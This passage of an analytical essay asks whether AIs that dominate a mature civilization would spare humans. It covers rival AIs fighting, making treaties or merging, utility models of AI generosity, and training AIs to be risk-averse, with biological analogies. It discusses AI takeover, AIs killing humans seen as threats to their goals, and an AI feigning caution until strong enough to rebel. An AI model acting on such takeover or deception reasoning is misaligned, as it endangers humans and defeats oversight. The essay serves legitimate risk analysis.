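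One AI could also come to dominate the others without attacking anyone. Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* describes how a country or company that claimed the solar system's unused resources might gain a billion times as much energy as Earth receives from the Sun. It could then outgrow its rivals. In the earlier growth model, everyone earned the same return on their resources, but here the first to expand would take the energy the others needed to catch up.

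Whoever controlled the Sun would be in the best position to send probes to other stars. A brief struggle within the solar system could therefore decide who owned most of the reachable universe, and the advantage of defence over attack would then protect the winner's holdings. Almost all the resources that anyone will ever use lie outside the solar system, so *How to Make the Future Better* suggests delaying large-scale space settlement and restricting grabs for resources beyond Earth.

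### Treaties and inspection

The more rivals waste on fighting, the more they could gain from an agreement. When r is 1, ten rivals each keep a hundredth of the prize, but each would keep a tenth if they agreed to divide it equally and not arm. With a thousand rivals, the same agreement would leave each with a thousand times as much as fighting would.

Rivals can't just agree to disarm, however, because one that secretly kept a few weapons could take everything. A treaty that allows some weapons is easier to maintain. Suppose two rivals with r equal to 1 agree to keep a tenth of the weapons they would otherwise have. Each would end up with 47.5% of the prize, compared with 25% if neither limited its weapons. A rival that cheated as profitably as possible would get about 71% in the first round, a gain of 23 percentage points. If the treaty then collapsed, the cheater would get 22.5 points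 less in every later round than if the treaty had held. Cheating is therefore unattractive to a rival that expects the contest to continue for long.

Garfinkel and Skaperdas explain that caring about the future can make war more likely if one successful attack removes the rival permanently, because victory then improves the winner's position for a long time. In an armed peace without a treaty, each of the two rivals keeps a quarter of V a year. A war gives each an even chance of having the whole of V every year afterwards, which is worth half of V a year on average. If the war destroyed ten years of total output and the two sides bore the loss equally, each side's average gain would make up for its share of the loss in 20 years. Patient rivals that cared only about their average winnings would therefore prefer war to an armed peace. They would prefer a treaty to both if they were sure the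 other side would keep it, because it would give them almost the same income as war without the destruction.

Beren Millidge, an AI researcher, thinks AIs could make such agreements much more easily than humans can. In a talk in December 2025, he said that humans have to judge one another's honesty from behaviour and facial expressions. Like Bostrom, he thinks AIs may be able to inspect each other's minds, including their source code, which could make deception almost impossible. They could also share their internal states directly rather than through words, and they would still remember a betrayal 60 years later.

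Inspection would be most useful against the secret rearmament that makes disarmament so risky. But an AI would have to know that the mind it was inspecting controlled the weapons, and that no other copy was hidden elsewhere. Even a perfect reading of that mind could not establish this, so the inspectors would also have to search factories, spacecraft and perhaps the insides of asteroids.

Millidge expects cooperation to develop only among agents that have roughly equal power, something to gain from trade, good communication, memories of how others have behaved, and ways to punish cheats. Their ability to calculate must also be limited. Humans follow general rules such as "do not steal" partly because they can't work out every case in which stealing would benefit them. AIs that could do so might still cooperate, but they would keep working out the best time to stop.

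Millidge acknowledges that AIs may not meet these conditions. If one wanted only paperclips and another only staples, they would have less to trade than humans, who want many different things. A very powerful AI might also not need partners. But he notes that an AI stronger than any single rival may be weaker than all of them combined, so weaker AIs could protect themselves by forming a coalition.

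Long lives are a weaker argument for cooperation than he suggests. He expects immortal AIs to cooperate more because they will meet many times. That is right if both rivals will survive, but if either could eliminate the other, a long future also makes victory more valuable.

Several readers of the talk raised a more serious objection, that AIs might develop trust and alliances among themselves but exclude humans, who would have little to offer as partners. One added that an agent that cooperates only because it benefits will betray its allies as soon as cooperation stops benefiting it. Millidge agreed that cooperation need not involve humans. His argument therefore gives a reason to expect AIs to lose less of their surplus to conflict, but no reason to expect them to share it with humans.

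### Merging

AIs might go beyond treaties and combine into a single agent. If one AI has 99% of the bargaining power and wants paperclips, and the other has 1% and wants staples, they could build a successor that gives 99% of the weight to paperclips and 1% to staples. Both would do better than if they fought, because neither would have to spend anything on weapons.

Millidge compares this to single cells joining to form animals. He argues that human empires stop growing partly because rulers cannot fully trust their generals and officials, whereas an AI could send a copy of itself. The merged mind would still have to guard against what he calls mind cancer, in which one part starts reproducing for its own benefit.

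Merging into a few large blocs would reduce the waste but might not end it. If r is 1, cutting the number of rivals from a thousand to ten raises the unspent share of the prize from 0.1% to 10%, and cutting it to two raises that share to 50%. Garfinkel and Skaperdas report that forming stable groups reduces fighting overall, even after counting disputes within the groups. But if keeping the peace inside a group takes resources, putting everyone in a single group is not usually the most efficient arrangement.

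*The Market for Protection and the Origin of the State* (Konrad and Skaperdas, 2006) reaches a more pessimistic conclusion about rival protectors. In its model, groups can protect themselves or rely on lords who offer security for profit. Competition between the lords typically uses up everything people save by sharing protection, and can leave them worse off than with no state at all. If AI blocs behaved like those lords, their members might gain nothing by joining.

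Distance limits how large a merged mind can become. A signal takes more than 16 minutes to cross a shell of collectors at Earth's distance from the Sun, so a mind that filled the shell would think slowly as a whole. A mind that extended to Alpha Centauri, the nearest star system, would wait almost nine years for a reply from there. Millidge concludes that a mind would have to settle other stars by creating successors that share its goals, and that it might stop expanding where it could no longer trust them. Merging therefore looks most practical inside one solar system, where attacks are easiest and rivals have the most to fear from each other. It looks least practical between stars, but defence dominance could keep spending on weapons low there anyway.

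If all the rivals merged, or one defeated the rest, the resulting singleton would not need to spend anything on outside enemies. Millidge thinks this may be the final outcome, since a singleton would be very hard to undo. A singleton formed by merger would have to offer each member something it wanted, but one that won a war could have any goal.

A merger could be much better for humans than a conquest, as long as at least one member cares enough to ask for Earth to keep its sunlight. Even an AI with just 1% of the bargaining power would need to give up only about one part in 22 million of its own share. The other members would have little reason to refuse, because the sunlight would come out of that AI's share and not theirs.

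## Preference models: what an agent does when its goals are nearly satisfied

An AI that has beaten its rivals, merged with them or made a lasting peace still has to decide how to use its resources. On the abundance view, humans would get some of these resources, since an extra unit is worth very little to an agent that already has a trillion. Whether this happens depends on how quickly returns diminish, both on the AI's own goal and on its concern for humans.

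### Dividing a trillion units

Suppose an AI has 10¹² units of resources and spends x of them on its own goal and h on humans. Economists describe an agent's preferences with a *utility function*, a formula that assigns higher numbers to outcomes the agent prefers. For a linear goal, such as making as many paperclips as possible, the formula can be x. For a goal with diminishing returns, a common choice is the natural logarithm, ln x. A small extra amount is then worth one-millionth as much to an agent with a million units as to an agent with one.

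The AI gives resources to humans as long as each unit given adds more to its total utility than spending that unit on the AI's own goal would.

| Own goal | Concern for humans | Where the AI stops | Humans receive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear: x | Linear: 10⁻⁹ × h | Never starts, because 10⁻⁹ is less than 1 | Nothing |
| Linear: x | Logarithmic: ln h | 1/h = 1 | 1 unit |
| Logarithmic: ln x | Logarithmic: 10⁻⁹ × ln h | 10⁻⁹/h = 1/x | About 1,000 units |
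| Logarithmic: ln x | Linear: 10⁻⁹ × h | 1/x = 10⁻⁹ | 99.9% of everything |

If the trillion units are the Sun's whole output, Earth's sunlight comes to about 450 of them. An AI with two logarithmic goals could therefore leave Earth as it is and have more than half of the humans' 1,000 units left over. A single unit is about 380 terawatts, roughly 20 times the energy humanity uses now, which is enough to grow everyone's food but not to light the planet. Even that single unit depends on giving ln h a weight of 1. With a weight of 10⁻⁹, humans would get 380 kilowatts, the food energy of 3,800 people.

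If an AI's concern for humans is linear, diminishing returns in its own goal raise the humans' share from nothing to 99.9%. The AI keeps a billion units, because beyond that point another unit adds less than a billionth to its own goal, which is less than it gains by giving the unit to humans. Its concern is slight for each unit but large in total, since the humans' share contributes 999 to its utility and its own goal contributes only about 21.

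More wealth doesn't always help humans either. If the AI had a thousand times as many units, an AI with a linear goal would still give humans nothing or one unit, while the AI with two logarithmic goals would give them a million units instead of 1,000. An AI with a logarithmic goal and a linear concern for humans gives them nothing until it owns a billion units, then gives them every unit after that. Such an AI might wreck Earth during early industrial growth even though it would later have been extremely generous.

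The logarithm also assumes part of the answer, that the AI would never leave humans with nothing, because ln h falls without limit as h approaches zero. Using ln(1 + h) removes that assumption. Humans then get nothing from the AI with a linear goal, but still get about 999 units from the AI with two logarithmic goals, as long as the weight on humans is well above one in a trillion.

Sparing Earth may also be an all-or-nothing choice. In that case, even without diminishing returns, an AI with a linear goal would spare the planet if it valued Earth's survival at more than 450 units of that goal, or about half a billionth of what it has.

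### Would an AI care even slightly?

Paul Christiano thinks a preference that small is quite likely. In his comment on *But why would the AI kill us?*, he says that a trillionth of humanity's resources is about $100 a year, and that most societies would spend far more than that on all sorts of goals. People protect the environment, avoid killing strangers they mostly don't care about, treat fictional characters well and respect gods they are fairly sure don't exist. He expects an AI's preferences to be messy too, and thinks it could easily end up with slight feelings for or against the civilization that created it.

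In an exchange with Nate Soares, Christiano defined kindness as the share of its resources an agent would spend helping weaker agents get what they want. He put humanity's share at more than a millionth. Humans are only one example, but he saw no good reason to expect AIs to be a million times less kind. AIs learn from human writing, and their developers reward them for being helpful. Competition would do little to remove such a small trait. This agrees with the growth model, in which giving away a billionth of income has almost no effect on an AI's final holdings.

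Christiano's definition matters because an agent that spends a fixed share of its wealth on humans behaves like the AI with two logarithmic goals. A billionth of kindness is enough for that AI to save Earth, but a weight of a billionth per unit has no effect on an AI whose goal and concern for humans are both linear. People who agree that an AI would care "a billionth as much" about humans could therefore still disagree about whether it would spare them.

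He found one counterargument compelling. Evolution shaped humans mostly before they were very clever, whereas developers keep training an AI as it becomes smarter. If kindness were a handicap in that training, the AI might eventually lose it. That requires training tasks in which kindness hurts performance substantially, since a tiny handicap would create little pressure to remove it.

Soares replies that making an AI care even a tiny amount about humans is almost as hard as giving it the right goals. He cites the orthogonality thesis, that an agent can combine nearly any level of intelligence with nearly any goal. A clever AI may therefore not develop any concern for humans on its own, so someone or something has to instill it. He thinks a weak preference for the right thing is no easier to create than a strong one, because the hard part is specifying what to prefer.

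In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*, Yudkowsky compares a superintelligence that won't spare Earth to Bernard Arnault, who won't give a stranger $77 of his $170 billion. He says he isn't claiming that Arnault has never done any good. But if Arnault spent $77 each on random things, his money would run out after about 2.2 billion of them, far fewer than the number of possible things. Many other goals would also take only a small share of an AI's resources, so the small share needed to spare humans can't explain why an AI would choose to spare them.

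Billionaires as a group look more generous. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), by MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, puts their total wealth at around $16 trillion. At a 5% return, that brings in $800 billion a year, of which they give away about $50 billion, or 6%. MacAskill and Moorhouse treat this as weak evidence that people won't give away a much larger share of their income if they become vastly richer. But even the present share would be ample for humans. An AI that had enclosed the Sun would give up only half a billionth of its income by leaving Earth its sunlight, and 6% is over 100 million times that. However, donors choose their causes, and nobody knows whether an AI would choose to help humans.

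Christiano also mentions that an AI may be impatient, which could matter more than the resources it would lose by sparing humans. Suppose keeping Earth livable delays an AI's plans by a month. A patient AI would lose about two parts in 100 billion of the galaxies it could reach. An AI that discounted the future by 5% a year would value everything 0.4% less because it arrived a month late, a loss about 200 million times as large. It would not wait if it cared about humans only enough to give up a trillionth of what it values.

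### Caring about humans in ways they would not choose

Christiano may be right that an AI would care slightly about humans, but *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?* objects that partly humanlike values are different from the full set of human values at a low weight. With the full set, human wishes would prevail once the AI had satisfied its other goals. With a partial set, the missing values could ruin the result. For example, an AI that shared every human value except the love of novelty might find the best possible day and repeat it forever.

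An AI's other preferences could also distort its concern for humans. People who want to preserve nature might remove the mosquitoes that kill children, or give painkillers to animals that parasites are eating alive. An AI that wanted to preserve humans might similarly edit them to suit its tastes. It might hold them to the moral views of the 2020s for tens of thousands of years, or steer their development towards something they would have found repellent. It might decide that all animals count about equally as people, and build a paradise for nematodes, the most numerous animals on Earth. It might move everyone into a small simulated world, where the first people to master the controls become permanent dictators.

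Soares thinks it moderately likely that an AI would care a little about something resembling humans, but he counts replacing people with improved copies as killing them. He also finds it plausible that an AI would record human brains and sell the recordings to aliens. Both outcomes would take very few resources, but most people wouldn't call either one survival.

Christiano thinks this makes helping someone sound harder than it is. Most people who try to help a creature and find that it hates the help will try something else. An AI that cared about human preferences could ask people whether they wanted it to edit them. Soares answered that people might agree to each step and still end up with a result they would have rejected at the start. By the end of the exchange, Soares thought it somewhat more likely than before that an AI would keep humans and warp them instead of killing them.

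Christiano's answer seems strong against the crudest outcomes, because an AI that cares at all about what people want can easily find out that they don't want to die. It is weaker against slow changes that people accept one at a time. It also depends on the AI caring about the people who exist now. An AI with a linear concern for "humans" might want as many satisfied human minds as possible, which would make the present population a poor use of energy. On the earlier physical estimates, the sunlight that reaches Earth could power about seven billion times as many minds if they ran as software at the thermodynamic minimum.

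The AI that gives humans 99.9% of everything could therefore be more dangerous to people alive today than the one that gives them 1,000 units. A limited concern for particular people requires far less from the AI and gives it no reason to replace them.

### Other goals that take the rest

In the table, the AI has only one goal besides its concern for humans. Yudkowsky expects training to produce something more like a hundred separate wants, at least one of which the AI could always satisfy further with a little more energy. One such want would be enough to make the AI enclose the Sun, even if the other 99 were easy to satisfy.

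Suppose the AI with a logarithmic goal and a linear concern for humans also has a linear goal of making paperclips, and each unit spent on paperclips counts for two billionths. It then keeps 500 million units for its original goal, spends the rest on paperclips and gives humans nothing. Even if the AI valued a unit spent on paperclips only slightly more than a unit spent on humans, it would spend everything humans would otherwise have received on paperclips.

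A logarithmic concern for humans protects them a little better, because the agent values the first units they receive more than later ones. But if the agent also had a linear goal with a weight of about two trillionths per unit, it would still give humans less than the 450 units that Earth needs.

MacAskill and Moorhouse likewise expect very rich agents in general to put most resources towards whichever preferences have the slowest diminishing returns. Those preferences could be altruistic, as people sometimes hope, since there is a limit to how much anyone can enjoy personally but no obvious limit to how many others they could help. But selfish wants can be linear too. Someone might want 2,000 blissful copies of themselves twice as much as 1,000, or collect galaxies for the pleasure of owning them, or build ever more shrines in their own honour.

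An AI with a limited goal might also build an AI with an unlimited one. Yudkowsky argues that a lazy AI could find it easiest to get what it wants by building a second AI that isn't lazy. An AI content with a million paperclips might build one that makes as many as it can, because that would also produce the million. This would be foolish if the second AI might turn against the first, so the argument works best for an AI that is confident it can control what it builds.

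### Status

Some wants have no limit because they depend on what others have. MacAskill and Moorhouse give the example of someone who wants more galaxy-sized art installations than a cosmic rival, who can always respond by building more.

How much this leaves for humans depends on how rivals measure status. Suppose two AIs each have a trillion units, and each one's satisfaction equals its share of all the monuments the two build, plus a billionth of the logarithm of what it spends on humans. Each AI would then spend nearly everything on monuments and about 4,000 units on humans, enough to supply Earth's sunlight almost nine times over. Once both AIs have built a great deal, another monument adds little to either one's share, so even a slight concern for humans eventually justifies some spending.

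If an AI is satisfied only by owning the largest monument, sparing Earth would leave it second to an otherwise identical rival that didn't spare it. But sparing Earth would decide the ranking only if the two AIs' resources matched to within half a billionth, and luck would usually separate them by much more. Caring about rank might even help humans if AIs competed to be the most generous, as human donors do when they pay to have a building named after them.

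Status races also waste resources, as arms races do. If two AIs agreed to halve the size of their monuments, they would keep the same ranking and free half their resources. Neither would give up what it wanted, so this should be easier to negotiate than a truce with an agent that values expansion for its own sake.

### Security

An AI that has achieved its goal can still have uses for more resources. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom considers an AI whose goal is to make at least a million paperclips. After making them, it can never be completely certain that it counted correctly, so it could use every resource it can get to keep checking and making spares. An AI that wanted the paperclips to last would also have reason to guard them.

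Suppose every tenfold increase in spending on guards lowers the risk of losing the paperclips by one percentage point. An AI with a logarithmic concern for humans, again with a weight of a billionth, would spend nearly all of its trillion units on guards but still give humans about 230,000 units, roughly 500 times what Earth needs. If the benefit of extra spending on guards diminished faster than this, humans would get more.

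Humans are in greater danger if the AI regards them as a risk to its goal. An AI that has everything it wants weighs human survival against the chance of losing its goal, rather than one use of energy against another. If it values human survival a billionth as much as its goal, it will kill humans who add more than one in a billion to that chance. If guarding humans takes as few resources as Christiano estimates, the AI would have the resources to keep them, but it would have to be very confident in its guards.

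Elliott Thornley, a philosopher who studies AI risk, suggests that an AI could make itself safer by "banking" part of its goal early. An AI that wants paperclips can make some now, and even one that wants paperclips to exist in the year 3000 could launch a supply into space. He expects AIs that dislike risk to look hard for ways to do this. An AI has less to fear from humans once part of its goal is achieved and can't be undone, but one that wants complete certainty could still try to eliminate them.

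### Trade

An AI that has satisfied its own goal may still have a use for its remaining resources, because it can trade them. An AI with a linear goal, which values each additional unit of resources equally, will always want more energy and matter. It can offer the first AI whatever that AI still values, such as protection or higher rank. Leaving the resources to humans would then mean giving up that trade. If the first AI wants nothing else, it has no reason to trade, so trade mostly strengthens the effect of wants like status and security.

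Trade can also help humans, because they need so little. MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine that most people want a pleasant world of a familiar kind, while a minority wants to fill the universe with as much wellbeing as possible. If the first group takes the Milky Way and the second takes all the other reachable galaxies, both get nearly everything they want. An AI that wanted only to keep Earth safe could make a similar bargain with a paperclip maker by offering almost all of its own territory in return for a guarantee of Earth's share.

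Two linear goals leave much less room for this kind of agreement. The paperclip and staple AIs would both want every galaxy. Apart from avoiding a war, they could gain from an agreement only if some object served both purposes, and the best object for one purpose will usually be a poor one for another.

MacAskill and Moorhouse conclude that the same bargaining procedure could produce very different results at different times. Suppose an agent wants a comfortable life first and as many galaxies as possible after that. While it is poor, a promise of comfort gives it most of what it cares about. Once it is rich, it already has comfort, so only galaxies are worth anything to it. Humans would therefore get better terms from such agents before the agents became rich, provided the agreement was binding.

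A rival could also threaten humans to extort territory from an AI that cares about them. MacAskill and Moorhouse worry that even a few threats, if carried out, could destroy much of the value of the future, especially if terrible things take fewer resources to create than good ones. A saturable concern for humans offers little protection, since the rival threatens to take away the first units, which the AI values most.

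Christiano suggests a trade that would work even on an AI with a linear goal and no concern for humans. Any civilizations that kept control of their AIs could run simulations containing AIs that wrongly believe they have taken over, and reward the AIs that spare the simulated humans. An AI that really had taken over could not be sure that it wasn't in one of these simulations. If it put the chance at one in a million, and the reward was a thousandth of a universe, it would expect to gain a billionth of a universe by sparing humans. That is about twice what it would lose by leaving Earth its sunlight.

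Soares finds such arguments relatively implausible. They also depend on some humans keeping control somewhere, because otherwise nobody would run the simulations or provide the reward. Still, the amount at stake is so small that an AI would have to be extremely confident that no such offer existed before it could ignore the possibility.

### Training AIs to want less

If linear goals are the problem, developers could try to build AIs without them. Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026), by Thornley and MacAskill, proposes training AIs so that money, computing power and other resources have sharply diminishing value to them. The aim is to make an AI with the wrong goals prefer a small, reliable payment to a gamble on taking over the world.

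They recommend the formula

u(w) = 1 − e^(−αw)

where w is the AI's wealth in dollars and α sets how quickly the value of money falls. Utility can never exceed 1. If α is 0.01, an AI with $1,000 already has 99.995% of all the utility that money could ever give it. It would take $40 for certain over an even chance of $100 or nothing, although the gamble is worth $50 on average.

Suppose this AI thinks a rebellion has a 50% chance of winning it the universe and otherwise leaves it with nothing. It also thinks there is a 51% chance that humans will keep a promise to pay it x dollars. It will cooperate if

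0.51 × (1 − e^(−0.01x)) > 0.50

which requires a payment of about $394. Spread over time at a discount rate of 10% a year, this comes to roughly 10 cents a day. At the same odds, an AI with a linear goal would demand about 98% of the universe, and it might trust so large a promise even less.

The formula leaves a wide margin for error. If α were 10,000 times smaller, the necessary payment would rise to about $3.94 million, or $1,000 a day, which is still far less than a very capable AI's work would be worth. Making AIs even more averse to risk could backfire. An overly cautious AI might choose a near-certain $10 from stealing over a 51% chance of $394 for good behaviour.

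Thornley and MacAskill also consider whether an AI would reason its way out of these preferences. Some cautious agents will refuse a favourable gamble once but accept it when they can repeat it many times. An agent with this formula will not, because if it rejects each gamble in an independent series, it also rejects the whole series. An AI that wants paperclips might also take over just to make the future more predictable, but they calculate that paying it slightly more would outweigh this motive.

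The bargain works only while the AI considers payment more likely than a successful rebellion. An AI that was almost certain of winning would rebel however little it valued the extra wealth. Thornley and MacAskill accept that payments may not restrain extremely powerful AIs. At technological maturity, an AI that controlled most of the economy would have little reason to fear a human rebellion, and even less reason to fear that its own would fail.

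Saturable goals might still affect what such an AI did with its wealth. If its utility followed the formula above, and each dollar spent on humans added another billionth of a unit, it would keep about $1,600 and spend the rest of the universe's resources on humans. If it had no concern for humans, it would gain almost nothing by taking their resources but would have no reason to leave them alone. Training an AI to want less gives even a slight concern for humans more influence over how it spends its wealth, but does not create that concern.

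Early experiments suggest that developers can teach some of this behaviour. In *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026) wrote short descriptions of a risk-averse character and trained four language models from the Qwen and Gemma families to act as if they always had the description in front of them. The descriptions included an instruction to use the formula with α set to 0.01 and a warning against timidity. The team then tested the models on hypothetical gambles with stakes up to astronomical sums.

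All four models became more risk-averse, and the Gemma models learned the character more fully on the standard questions. When the team changed the format, for example by replacing numerical probabilities with words like "likely", the best versions of the two Qwen models made the intended choice 90% and 95% of the time on average, compared with only 46% to 57% for models trained on the standard questions. The Gemma models showed no such advantage, and the larger one became too cautious on every question that tested the exact degree of risk aversion. All four models also became more likely to prefer immediate rewards. This side effect could be harmful in a powerful AI, because even a month's delay would greatly reduce a reward's value to an impatient agent.

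A model's answer about imaginary money is weak evidence of what it would do with a real chance of taking over. Thornley and MacAskill suggest paying AIs real money during training, then testing them on much larger gambles than any they have seen, such as training on prizes below $1,000 and testing on prizes up to $100,000. This would help, but even $100,000 is far less than what an AI could gain by taking over the universe. An AI that already wanted the universe might also pretend to be cautious until it was strong enough to stop pretending.

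Successfully training some AIs to be risk-averse could have little effect on who ends up owning the stars. Thornley and MacAskill expect such AIs to avoid risky investments, which would make it nearly impossible for them to take over gradually by growing rich. But other AIs would keep accumulating wealth. As Yudkowsky puts it, the fact that some people stop working after earning $1 million "doesn't prevent Elon Musk from existing". Unless all developers trained their AIs to be content with little, AIs with linear goals would probably hold most of a mature civilization's resources. Thornley and MacAskill propose paying the risk-averse AIs, before a mature civilization develops, to reveal any bad goals they have and to help make their more powerful successors trustworthy.

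## Observations from nature and human history

Living things have competed for limited resources for billions of years, and most people who ever lived were farmers or foragers with little to spare. Both cases are evidence about how much surplus competition leaves and who gets it, though neither closely matches a mature AI civilization.

### Bacteria in a flask

In 1988, the biologist Richard Lenski started 12 populations of the gut bacterium *E. coli* from a single strain. Each lives in a flask with a small amount of glucose. Every day, a researcher moves 1% of the liquid to a fresh flask, where the bacteria multiply 100-fold (about 6.6 generations) before the glucose runs out. The lab freezes samples every 500 generations and can revive them to compete against their descendants. *Simulating the host niche*, a 2026 review, says the experiment has passed 80,000 generations.

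*Sustained fitness gains and variability in fitness trajectories* (Lenski, Wiser and colleagues, 2015) tested nine of the bacterial populations at 40,000, 50,000 and 60,000 generations, using more than 1,100 contests against a common rival. All nine were still improving on the same diet, and their average fitness rose by 5.1% over those 20,000 generations. A curve with a ceiling had predicted a rise of 1.3%, and a curve that slows down but never stops rising had predicted 3.9%. If the second curve continues to hold, the bacteria's growth rate in competition with their ancestor will go from 1.72 times the ancestor's at 60,000 generations to about 2.25 times at a million. *Quantifying microbial fitness in high-throughput experiments* (Fink and Manhart, 2026) confirmed the long-term trend with two different measures of fitness, although they ranked the populations differently.

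In the flasks, small advantages in growth rate soon become decisive. A strain that grows 5% faster multiplies about 126-fold each day while its rival multiplies 100-fold. If it starts as one cell in a million, it will be in the majority after about 60 days. But a strain with a handicap of one billionth, roughly what a mature AI would lose by sparing Earth, would take more than 400,000 years to fall to half its rival's numbers. Chance would probably decide the outcome first, since only a few million cells survive each transfer.

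None of this made the flasks more productive. Kokko (2021), in *The stagnation paradox*, notes that the evolved bacteria yield fewer cells than their ancestor when each grows alone, although the cells are larger. In her example, a habitat can hold only two million individuals and starts with a million each of an old type and a new type that is 70% fitter. After one round, there are 1,259,260 of the new type and 740,740 of the old. Once the old type has died out, each member of the new type only replaces itself, and the population is no larger than before.

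The experiment resembles a mature civilization in having a fixed supply of resources and competitors that copy themselves. It also suggests that a civilization close to its technological limits might keep finding tiny improvements for a very long time. But the bacteria have no property. The researchers discard 99% of them every day, more or less at random, and the cells that multiply fastest fill the space. This is more like a race for empty galaxies than a settled civilization whose members can keep what they own.

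### Why one species does not take everything

Even in the flasks, one type did not always displace the others. *Coexisting ecotypes in long-term evolution emerged from interacting trade-offs* describes a population that split into two types, one forming large colonies and the other small ones. They have coexisted for more than 14,000 generations while both continued to evolve. *Correlated Allele Frequency Changes Reveal Clonal Structure and Selection* reports that competing lineages lasted over 10,000 generations in some populations, probably because of interactions between them. According to *Evolution and stability of complex microbial communities driven by trade-offs*, such coexistence was unexpected in a well-mixed flask with so little food. But bacteria change their surroundings, and the small-colony type can live partly on the other's waste. Another population evolved the ability to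 eat citrate, an additive that had been in every flask from the start.

In 1961, the ecologist G. Evelyn Hutchinson asked how dozens of species of ocean plankton could share the same water when they all need light and the same few nutrients. In steady conditions, the species that can survive on the least of a scarce nutrient should use it up until too little is left for any other species. Hutchinson suggested that conditions in nature change before any species can drive out the others. Ecologists have since added other explanations, such as viruses and grazing animals that do the most harm to whichever species is most common.

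Differences in what species need also help them coexist. In the 1970s, the ecologist David Tilman grew two freshwater algae together. *Asterionella* could survive on less phosphate and won when phosphate was scarce. *Cyclotella* could survive on less silicate and won when silicate was scarce. Between these extremes they coexisted, because each ran short of a different nutrient.

Beren Millidge argues that Malthusian competition need not make all competitors alike, since no single super-plankton has replaced all the others. One reason is that energy spent on one ability is not available for another, so specialists can beat generalists. Each new species also creates openings for others, and when one becomes very common, the rest gain by evolving ways to exploit or resist it. Millidge exaggerates when he describes the ocean as nearly uniform, since light fades with depth and nutrients vary with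 the season, but he is right that fierce competition and great variety can go together.

However, a variety of resources does not protect a species that competes worse than others for all of them. Tilman's two algae coexisted because one needed less phosphate and the other less silicate. A third alga that needed more of both nutrients than either of them would have died out in every mixture.

Ascensao, Abedi and colleagues (2025), in *Frequency-dependent fitness effects are ubiquitous*, found much the same with early mutants from Lenski's experiment. In about 80% of the pairs they tested, a strain's advantage depended on how common it was, and it usually shrank as the strain spread. They explain that fast growers finish the sugar sooner when they are in the majority, which leaves less time for their advantage to build up. In at least two pairs, the advantage reversed, so both strains could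 persist. Competition for food can only weaken an advantage, so those reversals must have had another cause. In most cases the weaker strain still loses, although simulations suggest that this typically takes hundreds of generations longer. In yeast too, short-term fitness largely but not entirely predicts long-term success, according to *An empirical long-term competition among natural yeast isolates*, which reports on over 300 strains grown together for up to about 720 generations.

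Humans who were worse than AIs at every job, and at using every resource, would be in the position of the third alga. A more hopeful comparison is with species that live on others without helping or noticeably harming them. Mites live in the hair follicles of most human adults, and barnacles ride on whales. They take so little that a host would gain almost nothing by evolving a way to get rid of them.

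In the growth model, selection hardly acts against an AI that gives away a billionth of its income, because the loss is so small. Selection would therefore do little to remove humans who used that share, just as it has not rid whales of barnacles. But a whale cannot decide to remove its barnacles, whereas an AI could decide to remove humans, however little they used.

### Whether competition produced human values

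Millidge thinks competition created human values such as kindness and friendship. Humans and their ancestors evolved under harsh competition, so he argues that we would have neither if competition destroyed everything worth caring about. A group whose members help one another can defeat people who fight alone. Anger makes people punish cheats, envy makes them resist anyone who is becoming too powerful, and curiosity leads them to explore. Societies then turned these drives into ideas such as duty and justice. He adds that liberal societies, which let people with different beliefs work together, outcompeted most others in the 18th and 19th centuries. Competing AIs might arrive at similar values for similar reasons.

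He gives slack much less credit. He says that when competition weakens, creatures drift away from what worked, and most changes to a well-adapted design make it worse. Island birds are a fairly good example. The dodo's ancestors flew to Mauritius, where they had no mammals to fear, and their descendants lost the ability to fly. This was probably not all drift, since flying takes energy. But being flightless left the dodo helpless when sailors arrived with pigs and rats, and the species died out within a century.

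Some of Millidge's critics think evolution could have solved the same problems with quite different drives, just as a crab and a mouse both walk but have very different legs. Others point out that companies have reputations and keep agreements, yet a world containing only companies would have nobody to care about. A further objection is that a sufficiently capable AI could work out when to explore or help without feeling curious or kind.

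One critic argued that neither slack nor competition reliably produces goodness. Millidge mostly agreed, saying that competition produced it in human evolution but does not always do so. Another reader replied that even this goodness developed among people of similar power, and that humans have often treated other animals badly.

The survival of human kindness is weaker support for the abundance view than it first appears. On the competition view, rivals displace agents that spend resources on things that do not help them compete. Kindness to relatives and allies did help our ancestors compete, so its survival is consistent with that view. Kindness to strangers and animals that can never repay it would be stronger evidence against it. People do show some of this, perhaps because evolution gave us general feelings of sympathy instead of a separate rule for every case. AIs trained on human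 writing might acquire something similar, but a mature civilization would have far more time than humans have had to remove such feelings, and much better tools.

### What slack is good for

Alexander's *Studies On Slack* (Slate Star Codex, 2020) argues that slack can lead to improvements that competition alone would miss. It imagines eyeless animals on another planet that could evolve an eye in three steps, each adding a part that requires 1% more food and is useless without the other two. Under perfect competition, an animal with one part always loses to an animal with none, so eyes never evolve. If competition is weaker, some animals with one or two parts survive long enough for their descendants to acquire the rest. With no competition, eyes would not spread even after they appeared, so the best level of competition is somewhere in between.

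Even when competition is imperfect, a small disadvantage can shrink a lineage's relative numbers quickly. If a lineage falls behind its rivals by 1% per generation, its numbers relative to theirs will halve in about 69 generations. At 2%, this takes about 34 generations. Luck, isolation or a run of good years could give the lineage more time.

An animal that competes less loses to its neighbours, but a group with enforceable rules can protect its members from one another. Alexander's examples include the human body, whose immune system kills cells that multiply for their own benefit, and universities, which give some researchers tenure so they can spend years on a project that might fail. He suggests that competing groups will tend to develop such rules when the rules make them stronger.

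Alexander illustrates this with the strategy game *Civilization*. Rome and China start close together and spend the early game attacking each other with axes. The Aztecs, alone on another continent, develop science and trade instead, and later cross the ocean and conquer both. Rome and China would have done better to make peace and build, if each could have trusted the other. Alexander also applies the idea to ancient Greece and Macedonia, but he calls that part "ungrounded". The game is not strong evidence about real empires either.

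Rules imposed from outside can also have ugly results. Alexander describes an experiment in which scientists favoured groups of insects that kept their numbers low, hoping that the insects would evolve to have fewer young. Instead, he says, the insects evolved to eat one another's young. The original study, published by the biologist Michael Wade in 1976, found that cannibalism was only one of several reasons for the lower numbers. Still, if an authority limited the number of AIs without specifying how to meet the limit, the AIs might meet it by deleting their rivals' copies.

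Alexander and Millidge disagree less than they seem to. Most of what creatures do with slack may be useless drift, as Millidge says, while a few experiments may help so much that a group gains by allowing them all. But this is a reason for slack only while there are useful designs left to discover. A technologically mature civilization has already found nearly all of them, so a group within it would rarely gain anything by allowing experiments that use a lot of resources. Rules against internal fighting would still help, because they would prevent waste. Alexander's argument is therefore a better reason to expect slack during growth than after it.

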